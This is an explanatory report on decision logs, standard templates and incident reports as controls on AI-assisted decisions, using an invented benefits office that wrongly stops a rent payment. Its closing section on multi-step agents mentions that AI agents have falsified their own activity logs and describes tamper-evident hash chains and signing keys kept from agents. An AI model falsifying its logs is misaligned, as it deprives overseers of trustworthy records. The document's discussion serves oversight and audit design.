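# Decision logs, standard templates and incident reporting as controls on AI-assisted decisions in organisations

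## The three controls and the errors they are meant to stop

Decision logs, standard templates and incident reports are records that organisations keep about AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system supplies a recommendation, score, draft or action and the organisation answers for the result. For example, a bank may use AI to score loan applicants, a hospital to suggest a diagnosis, or an employer to rank candidates. Regulators and standards bodies tell organisations to log each decision, document the system on a standard form and report what goes wrong, and some laws now require this. These bodies expect that people will take more care over decisions they must account for, and that errors that still happen will come to light sooner.

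Neither benefit is certain. Records cost staff time, and an organisation can keep excellent records of bad decisions.

### A wrongly stopped housing payment

The example throughout is an invented city benefits office that pays part of the rent of low-income households. Every month an AI tool compares each household's declared income with payroll data from employers and recommends continuing or stopping the payment. A caseworker then decides. Real welfare offices are moving in this direction. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), and DWP staff decide the claims it picks.

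Before the office adopts the tool, its manager completes a standard template, a form with fixed fields that everyone fills in the same way. In shortened form:

- Purpose: find housing payments that no longer match a household's income
- Role of the tool: it recommends, a caseworker decides
- Test: 2,000 past cases from this office; 6 in every 100 "stop" recommendations wrong
- Known weakness: back pay and corrected payslips can inflate income
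- Safeguard: caseworker opens the payslips before stopping a payment
- Who can suspend the tool: head of benefits
- Contact for claimants: appeals desk

Several of these fields follow *Documentation*, by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. It lists what an organisation might record about an AI system that supports decisions, including the system's intended use, its error rates, how the organisation tested it in the setting where it will run, and whom people can contact to query a decision.

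Once the tool is running, the office keeps a decision log: a record, entry by entry, of what it decided, who decided, on what information and with what AI output. One entry:

- Time: 3 March 2026, 10:42
- Case and caseworker: 20771; caseworker 14
- Tool and output: version 2.3; "stop payment", confidence 0.91, income above limit
- Information opened: payroll data
- Decision: stop payment
- Override: no
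- Caseworker's reason: income above limit

Six weeks later the claimant telephones, payslips in hand. Her employer had corrected a payslip in February, the payroll data contained both versions, and the tool added them together. The office now files a structured incident report, an account of a harmful or nearly harmful event in set fields, so that staff can compare one report with another:

- Date: 14 April 2026
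- Event: office stopped the payment of a claimant who still qualified
- Who noticed, and when: the claimant, 42 days after the decision
- Harm: six weeks of rent arrears; warning letter from the landlord
- AI output: "stop payment", log entry of 3 March
- Probable cause: payroll data contained the original and the corrected payslip
- Repair: finance team to pay the arrears by 16 April
- Further action: data manager to correct the payroll data and re-check all "stop" decisions since January, by 30 April

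If a colleague had spotted the double payslip before the rent fell due, the office would have had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and could have reported it on the same form. Together the records make up an audit trail, which is linked and in time order so that a later reader can reconstruct how a decision came about. Here the reader learns that the manager knew about corrected payslips before the tool went live and wrote down a safeguard, but the caseworker did not follow it.

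### Preventing, detecting and correcting

The terms for judging such records come from internal control, the part of accounting and management that deals with stopping and catching errors and fraud. A preventive control makes an error less likely, while a detective control reveals one that has already happened. Both terms appear in PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US-listed companies' controls over financial reporting, and in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which GAO, the US Congress's audit office, writes for federal agencies. According to GAO, the two types differ mainly in when they operate.

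Many practitioners add the corrective control, which repairs an error or removes its cause once someone knows of it. McGraw Hill's *Key terms*, an auditing glossary, defines it as a remedy for problems that detective controls have found. GAO instead treats timely correction as part of a detective control's purpose. Separating detection from correction is more useful here, because an office can be good at finding errors but slow to repair them. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) likewise sorts its proposed safeguards into preventative, detective and corrective measures.

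Each of the benefits office's records can, at least on paper, prevent errors and detect them.

| Record | As a preventive control | As a detective control |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The caseworker knows that a supervisor may read her reason, and opens the payslips first | A supervisor who samples the entries finds "stop" decisions taken on payroll data alone |
| Standard template | The manager has to look for the tool's weak points before the office uses it | An auditor compares the error rate on the form with the rate in daily use |
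| Structured incident report | Staff who have read about the double payslip watch for the next one | Several reports with the same cause point to a fault that a single complaint would not |

Which controls count as preventive depends on how strictly the term is defined. University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* reserves "preventative" for a hard stop, such as access permissions that keep unauthorised people out of a system. A decision log does not meet that definition, because the caseworker can type "income above limit" and carry on. It prevents errors only if it changes what she does before she types. The template comes closer, provided the office cannot switch the tool on without it. The distinction matters because GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, as they are generally the most cost-efficient, and to strengthen and speed up detection where prevention is not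 feasible. An office that counts its log as prevention may see less need for a stronger barrier, such as a screen that blocks a "stop" decision until someone has opened the payslips.

Under *AS 2201*, a control is deficient in design if it would miss its objective even when it works as designed, and deficient in operation if people do not carry it out as designed or lack the authority or competence to do so. The payslip check skipped on 3 March looks like a deficiency in operation, but it is arguably also one in design, because a busy caseworker could skip the check without anyone noticing. The classification affects the remedy, which would be retraining one person in the first case and changing the software for everybody in the second.

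None of these records restores a payment. GAO says a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly someone takes corrective action, which may address either the event or the process behind it. Paying the claimant's arrears addresses only the event. Until the data manager fixes the process by correcting the payroll data, every claimant whose employer reissues a payslip is exposed to the same mistake. Caetano and colleagues stress that one error in an automated system can reach an organisation's entire customer base at once, whereas one clerk who keeps making a mistake can affect only so many people. They cite consumer-lending cases from Australia's royal commission on banking in which errors in automated systems persisted for a significant period and no accountable person noticed or took adequate action.

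Correction can take years. In July 2021 Wandsworth Council in London stopped the housing benefit of a mother of three. Her arrears grew to about £20,000 and the council went to court to evict her, according to The Independent's *Council threatens mother-of-three with eviction after wrongly cutting housing benefit*. She fought the decision for three years. When her lawyers threatened a judicial review, the council conceded within two days that it had acted unlawfully, and it paid her £19,281.06. The council blamed an administrative error. Her lawyers believe that a DWP algorithm had probably marked her claim as high risk, but DWP could not verify this "due to a lack of information". A log entry recording the algorithm's output would have settled that point, but it would have got her the money sooner only if somebody at the council had read it and had the power to act.

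This is why the last two lines of the incident report matter more than the rest. COSO is a committee of five accounting, finance and auditing bodies, and GAO's standards broadly follow its control framework. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) calls for organisations to assess the severity, root cause and scope of each deficiency. They then send the findings to the people responsible for the repair and keep a log of remedies, with sign-offs by their owners.

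### Who reads the records

Managers, auditors and claimants need different things from the same facts, and managers need totals. In August 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development admitted that it had wrongly suspended some people's benefits because its staff had fallen behind with paperwork from a new mandatory review. *Another bungle over benefits*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that the ministry could not say how many people it had affected or for how long, because the information was in individual client files. Those files may have helped a caseworker dealing with one client, but they were of little use for measuring the size of the problem. Processing delays caused the error, not an AI recommendation, but an organisation that kept records of AI-assisted decisions in the same way would have the same difficulty counting its errors.

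For housing benefit, by contrast, DWP requires outcomes to be recorded. Its circular *A8/2025* (2025) obliges local councils in its accuracy scheme to record case reviews and their outcomes in their IT systems, which supply a national data extract. Under DWP's *A2/2026* (2026), councils receive funding for correct recording as well as for the reviews. Totals of these outcomes can show that a tool is performing poorly. DWP had justified its housing-benefit algorithm with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which published *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), obtained three years of results from the department. The Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that about two-thirds of the flagged claims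 were legitimate, so the algorithm was finding errors at roughly half the pilot's rate. Big Brother Watch put the cost of the needless checks at about £4.4 million.

Auditors and regulators need enough detail to test a decision without taking the manager's word for it. According to COSO, the amount needed depends on how much the organisation relies on the AI system. If a manager approves an accounting entry based on the AI output alone, COSO calls that reliance and expects records of the prompt, configuration and model version, along with evidence that the control works. If an employee redoes the match on all items or a sample, less evidence may be enough. COSO wrote this for financial reporting, but the caseworker who stopped a payment based on the tool's output was relying on it in the same sense.

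The claimant needs a plain-language reason for the decision and the name of someone who can change it. The ICO warns against giving people too much technical detail. DWP says it must keep some criteria in its new model confidential to protect the benefit system, but researchers complain that claimants learn too little about why the department selected them. Producing a separate version for each reader also costs money, and *Standardized Reporting*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists cost and information overload as the main drawbacks of standard templates.

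### Automation bias and overrides

One likely reason a caseworker might skip the payslips is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it misses, without checking. Acting on wrong advice, as happened on 3 March, is an error of commission; failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both by having participants prescribe medicines with the help of computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a necessary alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alerts. Physicians who used a large language model for diagnosis showed the same bias in a randomised study cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*.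 Better tools do not remove the problem and may make it worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation of varying accuracy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. Of these, accountability is the one a log might change.

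An override is a human decision that departs from the AI system's recommendation. (Auditors also use the term "management override" for a manager getting round a control.) The right to override is the benefits office's main protection against a bad recommendation, but it can exist in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for a real right to override. The caseworker has to know that she may depart from the advice, and her training has to include cases in which the tool was wrong. Overriding must not harm her career, which is hard to guarantee where managers judge staff by cases closed per day. She also needs to see the tool's confidence, its main reasons and its limits when she decides. A log of overrides is informative but easy to misread. If caseworkers override one recommendation in a hundred, the tool may be very good or they may have stopped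 checking its recommendations, and some overrides will themselves be mistakes. Someone has to check a sample of cases against the facts to find out which decisions were right.

### What would count as better defences

An organisation's defences are the measures it uses to stop errors or catch them before they cause lasting harm. With better defences, the benefits office would make fewer wrong decisions per thousand, including decisions to continue payments it should have stopped. Someone would notice a wrongly stopped payment in less than 42 days, and the office would correct it promptly. Once the data manager has dealt with corrected payslips, they should not appear as a cause in later incident reports.

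The error rate is the hardest of these to measure, because the office knows only about the errors that someone finds. An empty incident file is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare. *AS 2201* likewise says that an auditor who finds no misstatements may not infer that a given control is effective, and has to test the control directly. The office would do best to have people who took no part in the decisions re-check a random sample each month, whether or not anyone has complained.

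The number of completed forms is a poor substitute for any of this. It measures effort, and staff can raise it by entering the same reason on every form. COSO describes the aim of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork". Other counts of activity have the same weakness, and some reward the wrong thing. One DWP indicator compares the value of each council's weekly benefit reductions with an expected value. Based on DWP's description, a wrongly stopped payment would presumably count as a reduction, at least until someone reversed it.

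This does not make checks dispensable. Audit Scotland found in 2026 that Fife Council's benefits service had made significantly fewer management checks for two years to process claims faster. Measured accuracy had stayed relatively strong, but the auditors saw a material risk. The financial penalties the council faces depend on its error rate, not on how many checks it makes, and with fewer checks it is also less able to tell whether accuracy is slipping.

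Few studies track these measures in AI-assisted offices both with and without a given record. A randomised trial cited in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on US food benefits, found that accurate chatbots can help caseworkers answer factual questions, but this doesn't show whether a log would have caught inaccurate answers. Hospitals, airlines and audit firms have used forms, logs and incident reports for far longer, and researchers there have sometimes been able to compare outcomes. Their findings apply to a benefits office to the extent that the controls work in the same way, for example because a professional expects to explain her decisions or a reader spots a pattern across reports. The findings are a less reliable guide to errors that software repeats across thousands of cases before anyone complains.

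## Why a record might prevent an error or reveal one

A decision log might make a benefits caseworker more careful because she fears that her mistakes will be found, because people think differently when they expect to explain themselves, or because a compulsory field makes her check something she would have skipped. The first two reasons depend on someone reading the log, but a compulsory field can help even if nobody does.

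### Deterrence and forced attention

In deterrence theory, a person tempted to skip a required step weighs the gain against the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a supervisor reads one log entry in twenty, at random. A caseworker who decides one case without opening the payslips runs a 5% risk that the supervisor will read that entry. If she does this twenty times in a month, the risk that the supervisor reads at least one of those entries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Even light review can therefore discourage a habit, provided the log shows which documents she opened. If it shows only her decisions, the supervisor has to work out which ones were wrong, which is much harder.

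Fear of discovery doesn't prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making. A caseworker who has never heard of corrected payslips will add up the wrong income without realising it. There is also little evidence that punishment is what makes accountability work. GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), from a World Bank programme on citizen oversight of public services, examined 11 meta-reviews and found many theoretical arguments for sanctions but limited empirical evidence that they were key.

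A record can also force attention to a fact by including a field that the caseworker cannot fill in without looking that fact up. The "reason" field on 3 March did not do this, because her entry, "income above limit", only repeated the tool's output. If the record had included a field for the net pay on the latest payslip, she would have had to check the payslips and might have noticed that there were two versions.

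A stronger design hides the tool's recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own decision. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), research shows that this reduces overreliance on AI, but people like and trust it less than designs that show the advice straight away. That is a practical problem because staff who resent a field may type whatever is quickest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists a milder option, showing a range instead of a single figure.

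### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) treats accountability as a set of important questions: who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), the standard review of the research, examines when accountability weakens people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse.

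Accountability favours careful thinking under fairly specific conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable. They should not know what their audience thinks, and the audience should judge how they reached the decision as well as how it turned out. A summary of Tetlock's findings in City Ethics' *Summer Reading* adds that people must believe the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy.

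When people record their reasons matters because those who have taken a position tend to defend it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, and had some write down their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. People who expected to justify themselves and wrote afterwards tended to produce arguments for what they had already said, a response called defensive bolstering. They did so even though they had known from the start that they would be accountable, so it is not enough for the caseworker to know about the log. If the reason field opens only after she has clicked "stop payment", she will probably write a defence of stopping it.

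The audience's views matter because agreeing with a known opinion takes little effort. When people don't know what the audience thinks, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, which Tetlock and colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. A caseworker usually knows roughly what her manager thinks. If the manager chose the tool and praises its savings, following the tool is the safe choice.

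*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that people who must justify their procedure search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and are less inclined to keep spending on something that is failing than people who are judged on results. One proposed explanation is that judging people on results they cannot control raises their stress and makes their thinking rigid. Another is that a demand for accuracy gives them no guidance on how to be accurate. The benefits office also has a practical reason to look at process, because the supervisor can see today whether the caseworker opened the payslips but may not learn for weeks whether the decision was right.

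In one experiment that Patil and colleagues cite, outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that called for holistic judgement but worsened it on simple analytical ones. Outcome accountability is also easy to manipulate. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company.

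Patil and colleagues themselves raise the most serious doubt about applying this research to offices. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think broadly. Organisations usually have settled views on good procedure, which people can satisfy without much thought. A standard template makes this worse because it shows staff what the reader wants. Fixed fields make records comparable, which helps detect errors, but they may weaken the effect on thinking. An office could try to get both benefits by keeping the facts in fixed fields and adding one open question, such as what evidence would change the decision.

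The wording of a form might also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast "we ask that you explain" with "you will be required to explain", and note that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent.

How far the conditions apply in real offices is uncertain. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments, found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions, but notes that the findings do not always transfer to public administration. City Ethics points out that Tetlock's studies involved no self-interest or strong emotion. A caseworker with a target for closed cases, however, has an interest in finishing quickly.

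### How records can make decisions worse

The conditions also imply that a badly designed log could do harm. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) surveys the ways accountability distorts officials' decisions. In the benefits office, the most likely distortion is defensive recording, in which the caseworker writes to protect herself from a future investigator rather than to inform a colleague. She leaves out her doubts and copies the policy's wording. She may also choose the decision that is easiest to justify, even when she thinks another would be better. Tetlock and Mellers list risk aversion and a dislike of ambiguity among the known side effects of accountability.

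Defensive recording also makes errors harder to detect. Every statement in such an entry may be true, but the caseworker will leave out that she had forty cases to close and did not open the payslips. Her manager would need that information to see that the workload was causing errors.

Box-ticking is a different response, in which people put as little effort as possible into the record. Tetlock and Mellers say that defenders of outcome accountability worry that checks on process become rituals meant to deflect awkward questions. An auditor could probably tell box-ticking from defensive recording, because a box-ticker's entries would be quick and nearly identical, while a defensive writer's would be careful and one-sided. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who approve AI recommendations faster than anyone could check them, which an auditor can do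 from the times in a log.

People can also blame an AI for a decision. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this a moral buffer, because the computer distances people from the consequences of their actions and they feel less responsible. Her example is APACHE, which hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation, but Cummings fears that overworked staff who have seen it make accurate recommendations could come to let it make the decision, and then feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. A decision log could strengthen this effect, because a line such as "stop payment, confidence 0.91", which an auditor needs to reconstruct the decision, also gives the caseworker a written reason to blame the system.

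The evidence on whether people can shift blame to a machine is mixed. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person. Advice may work differently from delegation. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when decision-makers followed advice, slightly more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI one. A caseworker who takes a tool's advice but keeps the power to decide may therefore have a weaker excuse than she expects.

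People seem to feel more responsible for an outcome when they have a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone while an AI system limited them to one, two, four or six possible actions. Those with only one action felt less responsible for a crash, while those with two felt as responsible as those with six. This was an online simulation without real consequences, but it suggests that a caseworker will feel responsible for following the tool if she could realistically have done something else.

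### If only overrides need a written reason

Organisations can make overriding an AI unrealistic without forbidding it. If a caseworker must write a reason when she overrides the AI but not when she agrees with it, agreeing becomes the easier choice. Such a rule still has some appeal. It adds little work, since overrides are often rare, and *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for AI in journalism, recommends recording when and why people depart from the AI's suggestions, in the hope that this will make their professional autonomy visible.

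A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let p be the probability, in the caseworker's own view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let B be the effort she would willingly spend to avoid a wrong decision, and c the extra effort of an override. Following the tool then has an expected cost to her of pB, and overriding it costs (1 − p)B + c. She overrides only if

p > 1/2 + c/(2B).

If overriding the tool requires no paperwork, the reviewer overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If an override requires a written reason that takes two minutes, and she would spend ten minutes to avoid an error, she overrides only when she thinks the chance that the tool is wrong is above 60%. She will then follow some recommendations that she believes are probably wrong. If writing the reason takes as long as she would spend to avoid an error, she never overrides.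 If accepting and overriding require equally long written reasons, the threshold returns to 50% because the paperwork no longer favours accepting.

Besides typing, c includes the risk of criticism, because an override leaves an explanation under the caseworker's name that someone can criticise later, while agreement leaves only "Override: no". Some evidence from medicine suggests that fear of such criticism is reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patients had then come to harm. Summing up the US experimental evidence, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when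 they reject AI recommendations. A caseworker could easily expect the same treatment from a benefits manager, although a manager is not a jury.

Requiring a reason only for disagreement also makes errors harder to detect. Automation bias leads people to agree with the tool when it is wrong or fail to act when it raises no alarm, and the rule doesn't require a written reason in either case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

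Another option is to require a reason when a decision has serious consequences. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that officials should give their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions instead of just confirming or rejecting the AI's output. The benefits office could require a reason for every stopped payment, whether or not the tool recommended it. Officials would then find it easier to continue payments, including some that should stop, but the office might accept this if it considers a wrongly stopped payment the worse error.

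### How many errors a log would reveal

A log reveals an error only if the office logs the decision, the entry contains usable information, someone reviews it, and the reviewer recognises that something is wrong. The share of errors detected is the product of the shares that meet each condition in turn. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. The shares below are invented for illustration.

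| Step | Share that passes | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 95% | 190 |
| Usable fields | 70% | 133 |
| Reviewed | 5% | about 7 |
| Recognised | 60% | about 4 |

Multiplying 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.60 gives about 0.02, so the office catches about 4 of its 200 errors. Logging every decision would hardly change that number, perfect reviewers would raise it to about 7, and doubling the number of reviews would raise it to about 8. If supervisors read every entry, they would find only about 80, because errors would still be lost at the other steps.

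Supervisors can do better than a random sample by concentrating on suspicious entries, such as "stop" decisions made without opening the payslips. They might then review much more than 5% of the errors while reading only 5% of the entries. But this approach finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to look for, so part of the sample should stay random.

If all 200 errors have the same cause, as they could with the double payslip, the data manager can search for the others once a supervisor understands one case. If each error has a 2% chance of detection and the reviews are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Someone might need to see two before suspecting a pattern, and the chance of catching two or more is about 91%.

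Rarer faults take longer to find. A fault that affects ten decisions a month has about an 18% chance of being found in the first month and about a 91% chance within a year. An error that happens only once has a 2% chance of being found. Sampled logs are therefore much better for finding repeated faults than single errors. An easy way to complain is likely to help a claimant with an unusual case more than a supervisor's sample would.

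All this rests on the strong assumption that the reviews are independent. The 60% recognition rate could mean that reviewers spot any given error six times out of ten, or that they always recognise six kinds of fault out of ten and never recognise the other four. In the second case, the chance of discovering a fault that affects 200 decisions is about 60%, and reading more entries will barely raise it, because reviewers will miss the other four kinds however many entries they read.

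The double payslip could be such a fault. The entry of 3 March shows an income above the limit and a decision to stop the payment, which looks correct to a reviewer who has not seen the payslips. Reviewers may also trust the tool as much as the caseworker did. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 40 policies, concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight such policies expect. The office could reduce this risk by giving reviewers the source documents and hiding the tool's recommendation until they have reached their own view.

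*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that certain subtle errors and forms of discrimination may show up only in aggregate. If the office counted its "stop" decisions by employer, it might find a cluster at the companies that often reissue payslips. Such a count uses every logged decision instead of a 5% sample, but it works only if the log has a field for the employer and staff fill it in consistently.

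### What two minutes per entry costs

If each entry takes two minutes, 10,000 entries a month take about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. If the log's only benefit were the four errors caught by review, and these were unrelated to one another, caseworkers would spend about 83 hours on entries for each error caught, not counting supervisors' time. Few offices would accept that. The log would be much easier to justify if one of the four errors led the data manager to 200 wrongly stopped payments.

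Prevention could also justify the time spent on the log. If the log made caseworkers careful enough to avoid one error in ten, it would prevent 20 errors a month, at about 17 hours of logging each. For isolated errors, the main reason to keep a log is therefore prevention, the benefit that depends on Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An office that adds the log without adding staff may not get this benefit at all, because caseworkers may make up the 333 hours of logging by opening fewer payslips.

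Software can fill in the time, the tool's version, its output and the documents opened. If that cut the caseworker's part to half a minute, the monthly total would fall to about 83 hours. Those fields help a later reader but do not make the caseworker think. If the office wants the log to prevent errors, it should use her half minute for a question she can answer only by looking at the payslips.

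## What a decision log must contain and how it is protected

The benefits office's entry of 3 March leaves out details an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision. It mentions payroll data without recording the figures, and it gives the tool's version but not that day's settings. A fuller entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry for 3 March | Question that nobody can answer without it |
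|---|---|---|
| Input data | Copy of the payroll data, with two February payslips | Did the tool receive both payslips? |
| Model and prompt version | Tool 2.3, prompt 7 | Did the errors begin with an update? |
| Settings | Income limit; minimum confidence for "stop" | Would last month's settings have led to the same advice? |
| AI output | "Stop payment", 0.91 | Did the tool make the mistake, or did the caseworker? |
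| What the human saw | Recommendation and total income; payslips behind a link | Could she have noticed the second payslip? |
| Human's action | Stopped payment; did not open payslips | Did she follow the safeguard? |
| Human's reason | Income above limit | Did she have grounds of her own? |
| Time | Advice shown 10:41:15; decision 10:42:00 | Did she have time to check? |
| Approver | Head of benefits, who allowed version 2.3 on condition that caseworkers open payslips | Who accepted the known weakness, and on what terms? |
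| Outcome | Added 14 April: claimant still qualified | How often is a "stop" decision wrong? |

The log has to contain a copy of the input data, or a reference to a version that nobody can change. If it has only an ordinary link to the payroll data, anyone who follows the link after the data manager corrects the data will see the right income but not the error that explains the tool's advice.

Recording versions and settings matters most when many people can change a system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the assistant was in use at the time, which prompt template and generation settings it used, and whether anyone had applied an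 emergency fix. In many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Their other case is a hospital assistant that drafts visit notes. Safety staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results, often after visits where the clinician used a draft. They want to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits, which they can work out only if the hospital kept both the draft and the final note. The benefits office likewise has to store the tool's advice separately from the caseworker's decision.

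The log should record what the caseworker saw on screen, which is easy to leave out because the information was in the system anyway. If her screen showed only a total and the payslips were three menus away, retraining her would achieve little. The office can log the version of the screen layout and the values it displayed instead of taking a screenshot for every case.

"Approver" can mean the person who signs off a decision or the person who allowed the tool into use. Ojewale and colleagues want the log to include approvals of the tool, along with the approver's reasons and any conditions or exceptions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential decision should have a named owner, and that the organisation should record any challenge before it acts. If the challenge is logged afterwards, a reader can see that the organisation heard it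 but can't tell whether it could have changed anything.

### What existing formats leave out

Logging software that an office buys is likely to lack some of these fields. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions. Machine-learning tools log the model and its output, rule engines log which rules applied, and monitoring systems log whether servers and data feeds were working. Governance frameworks specify what organisations should record but supply no format. Solozobov found no format that covered all four areas. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a rule engine, which records the rule, the input and the result but has no fields for a model's details or a human override. He considered only formats with a published definition of each field. He also made the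 comparison to support his own format, so someone else might judge the existing ones less harshly.

Solozobov's format has ten compulsory fields: the format's version number, the decision's ID and type, whether a model, a rule or a person made it, the result, whether anyone overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a code that protects against tampering, and the level of detail. An entry with only these fields would be valid, but it would not help anyone find the double payslip, because inputs and model versions are recorded only at the more detailed levels. This short version is meant for systems that make decisions very quickly. Solozobov estimates that a full entry takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes. At 10,000 decisions a month, the benefits office would need at most 200 megabytes of storage each month, so space is no reason to leave anything out.

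The format has two weaknesses that matter more to such an office. It has no field for what the human saw. It also requires a name and a reason when someone overrides a model, but only a "no" in the override field when they agree with it, so agreeing is easier. The office could avoid the second problem by logging the tool's recommendation and the caseworker's decision as two linked events, because the format always requires a name and a reason for a person's decision.

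### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has rewritten the entries. A tamper-evident log lets a later reader notice changes, though it does not prevent them. The usual method relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find a second text with the same hash as the first.

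In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Ojewale and colleagues built a small demonstration program that works this way, using a standard function called SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three entries from the benefits office, with invented four-character hashes in place of SHA-256's usual 64 characters.

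| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 20771: stopped payment, did not open payslips | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Case 20772: continued payment | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Case 20773: continued payment | a94b | 03df |

Suppose someone changes entry 1 to "opened payslips" after the claimant complains. An auditor's program recalculates the hashes from the top. Entry 1 gives 5b20, which does not match the stored 7c1e. If the editor has also replaced the stored hash with 5b20, entry 1 looks correct, but entry 2 still has 7c1e as its previous hash. Changing that alters entry 2's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The editor therefore has to recalculate the hash of every later entry to hide one edit.

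A computer can do that in moments, and anyone can use the hash function, so a person who can write to the whole log can rebuild the chain and leave no visible break. The log therefore needs a check that this person cannot alter. For example, the office could send the latest hash to its external auditor every evening. If the auditor holds 03df but the rebuilt log ends in e612, someone has changed an entry.

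Another option is a digital signature. A separate service signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends keeping the signing key away from the AI agent whose actions it certifies, and storing the signed receipts where the agent cannot reach them. The office should apply the same rule to its managers and system administrators. The signing service must also reject a second version of an old entry, or an administrator could submit the rebuilt chain for signing.

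Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect. If someone removes the last of three entries, the first two still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short. But with a simple chain, this works only if the auditors know from another source the latest hash or how many entries there should be.

Hash-chaining is fast enough for an office of this size. One hash-chained system in Solozobov's review handles about 130 actions a second, a rate at which it could process a month of the office's decisions in less than a minute and a half.

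A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when someone made it. If the caseworker ticks "opened payslips" without opening them, the chain protects the false entry just as it would a true one. The chain also cannot prove that the log is complete, because a decision that nobody logged leaves no gap in it. The office can find some of these problems by comparing the log with records from other systems. Every stopped payment in the finance team's accounts should have a log entry, and the document system can show whether anyone opened the payslips.

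### When an agent takes many steps

An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. In the benefits office, an agent might fetch the payroll data, look for payslips, calculate the income, check it against the limit, stop the payment and write to the claimant. A log of the final action alone would not show where an error began. Each step needs its own entry that identifies the previous step, the tool the agent used, what the agent sent and received, and the permission it acted under. AI agents have falsified their own activity logs, so software separate from the agent should write these entries.

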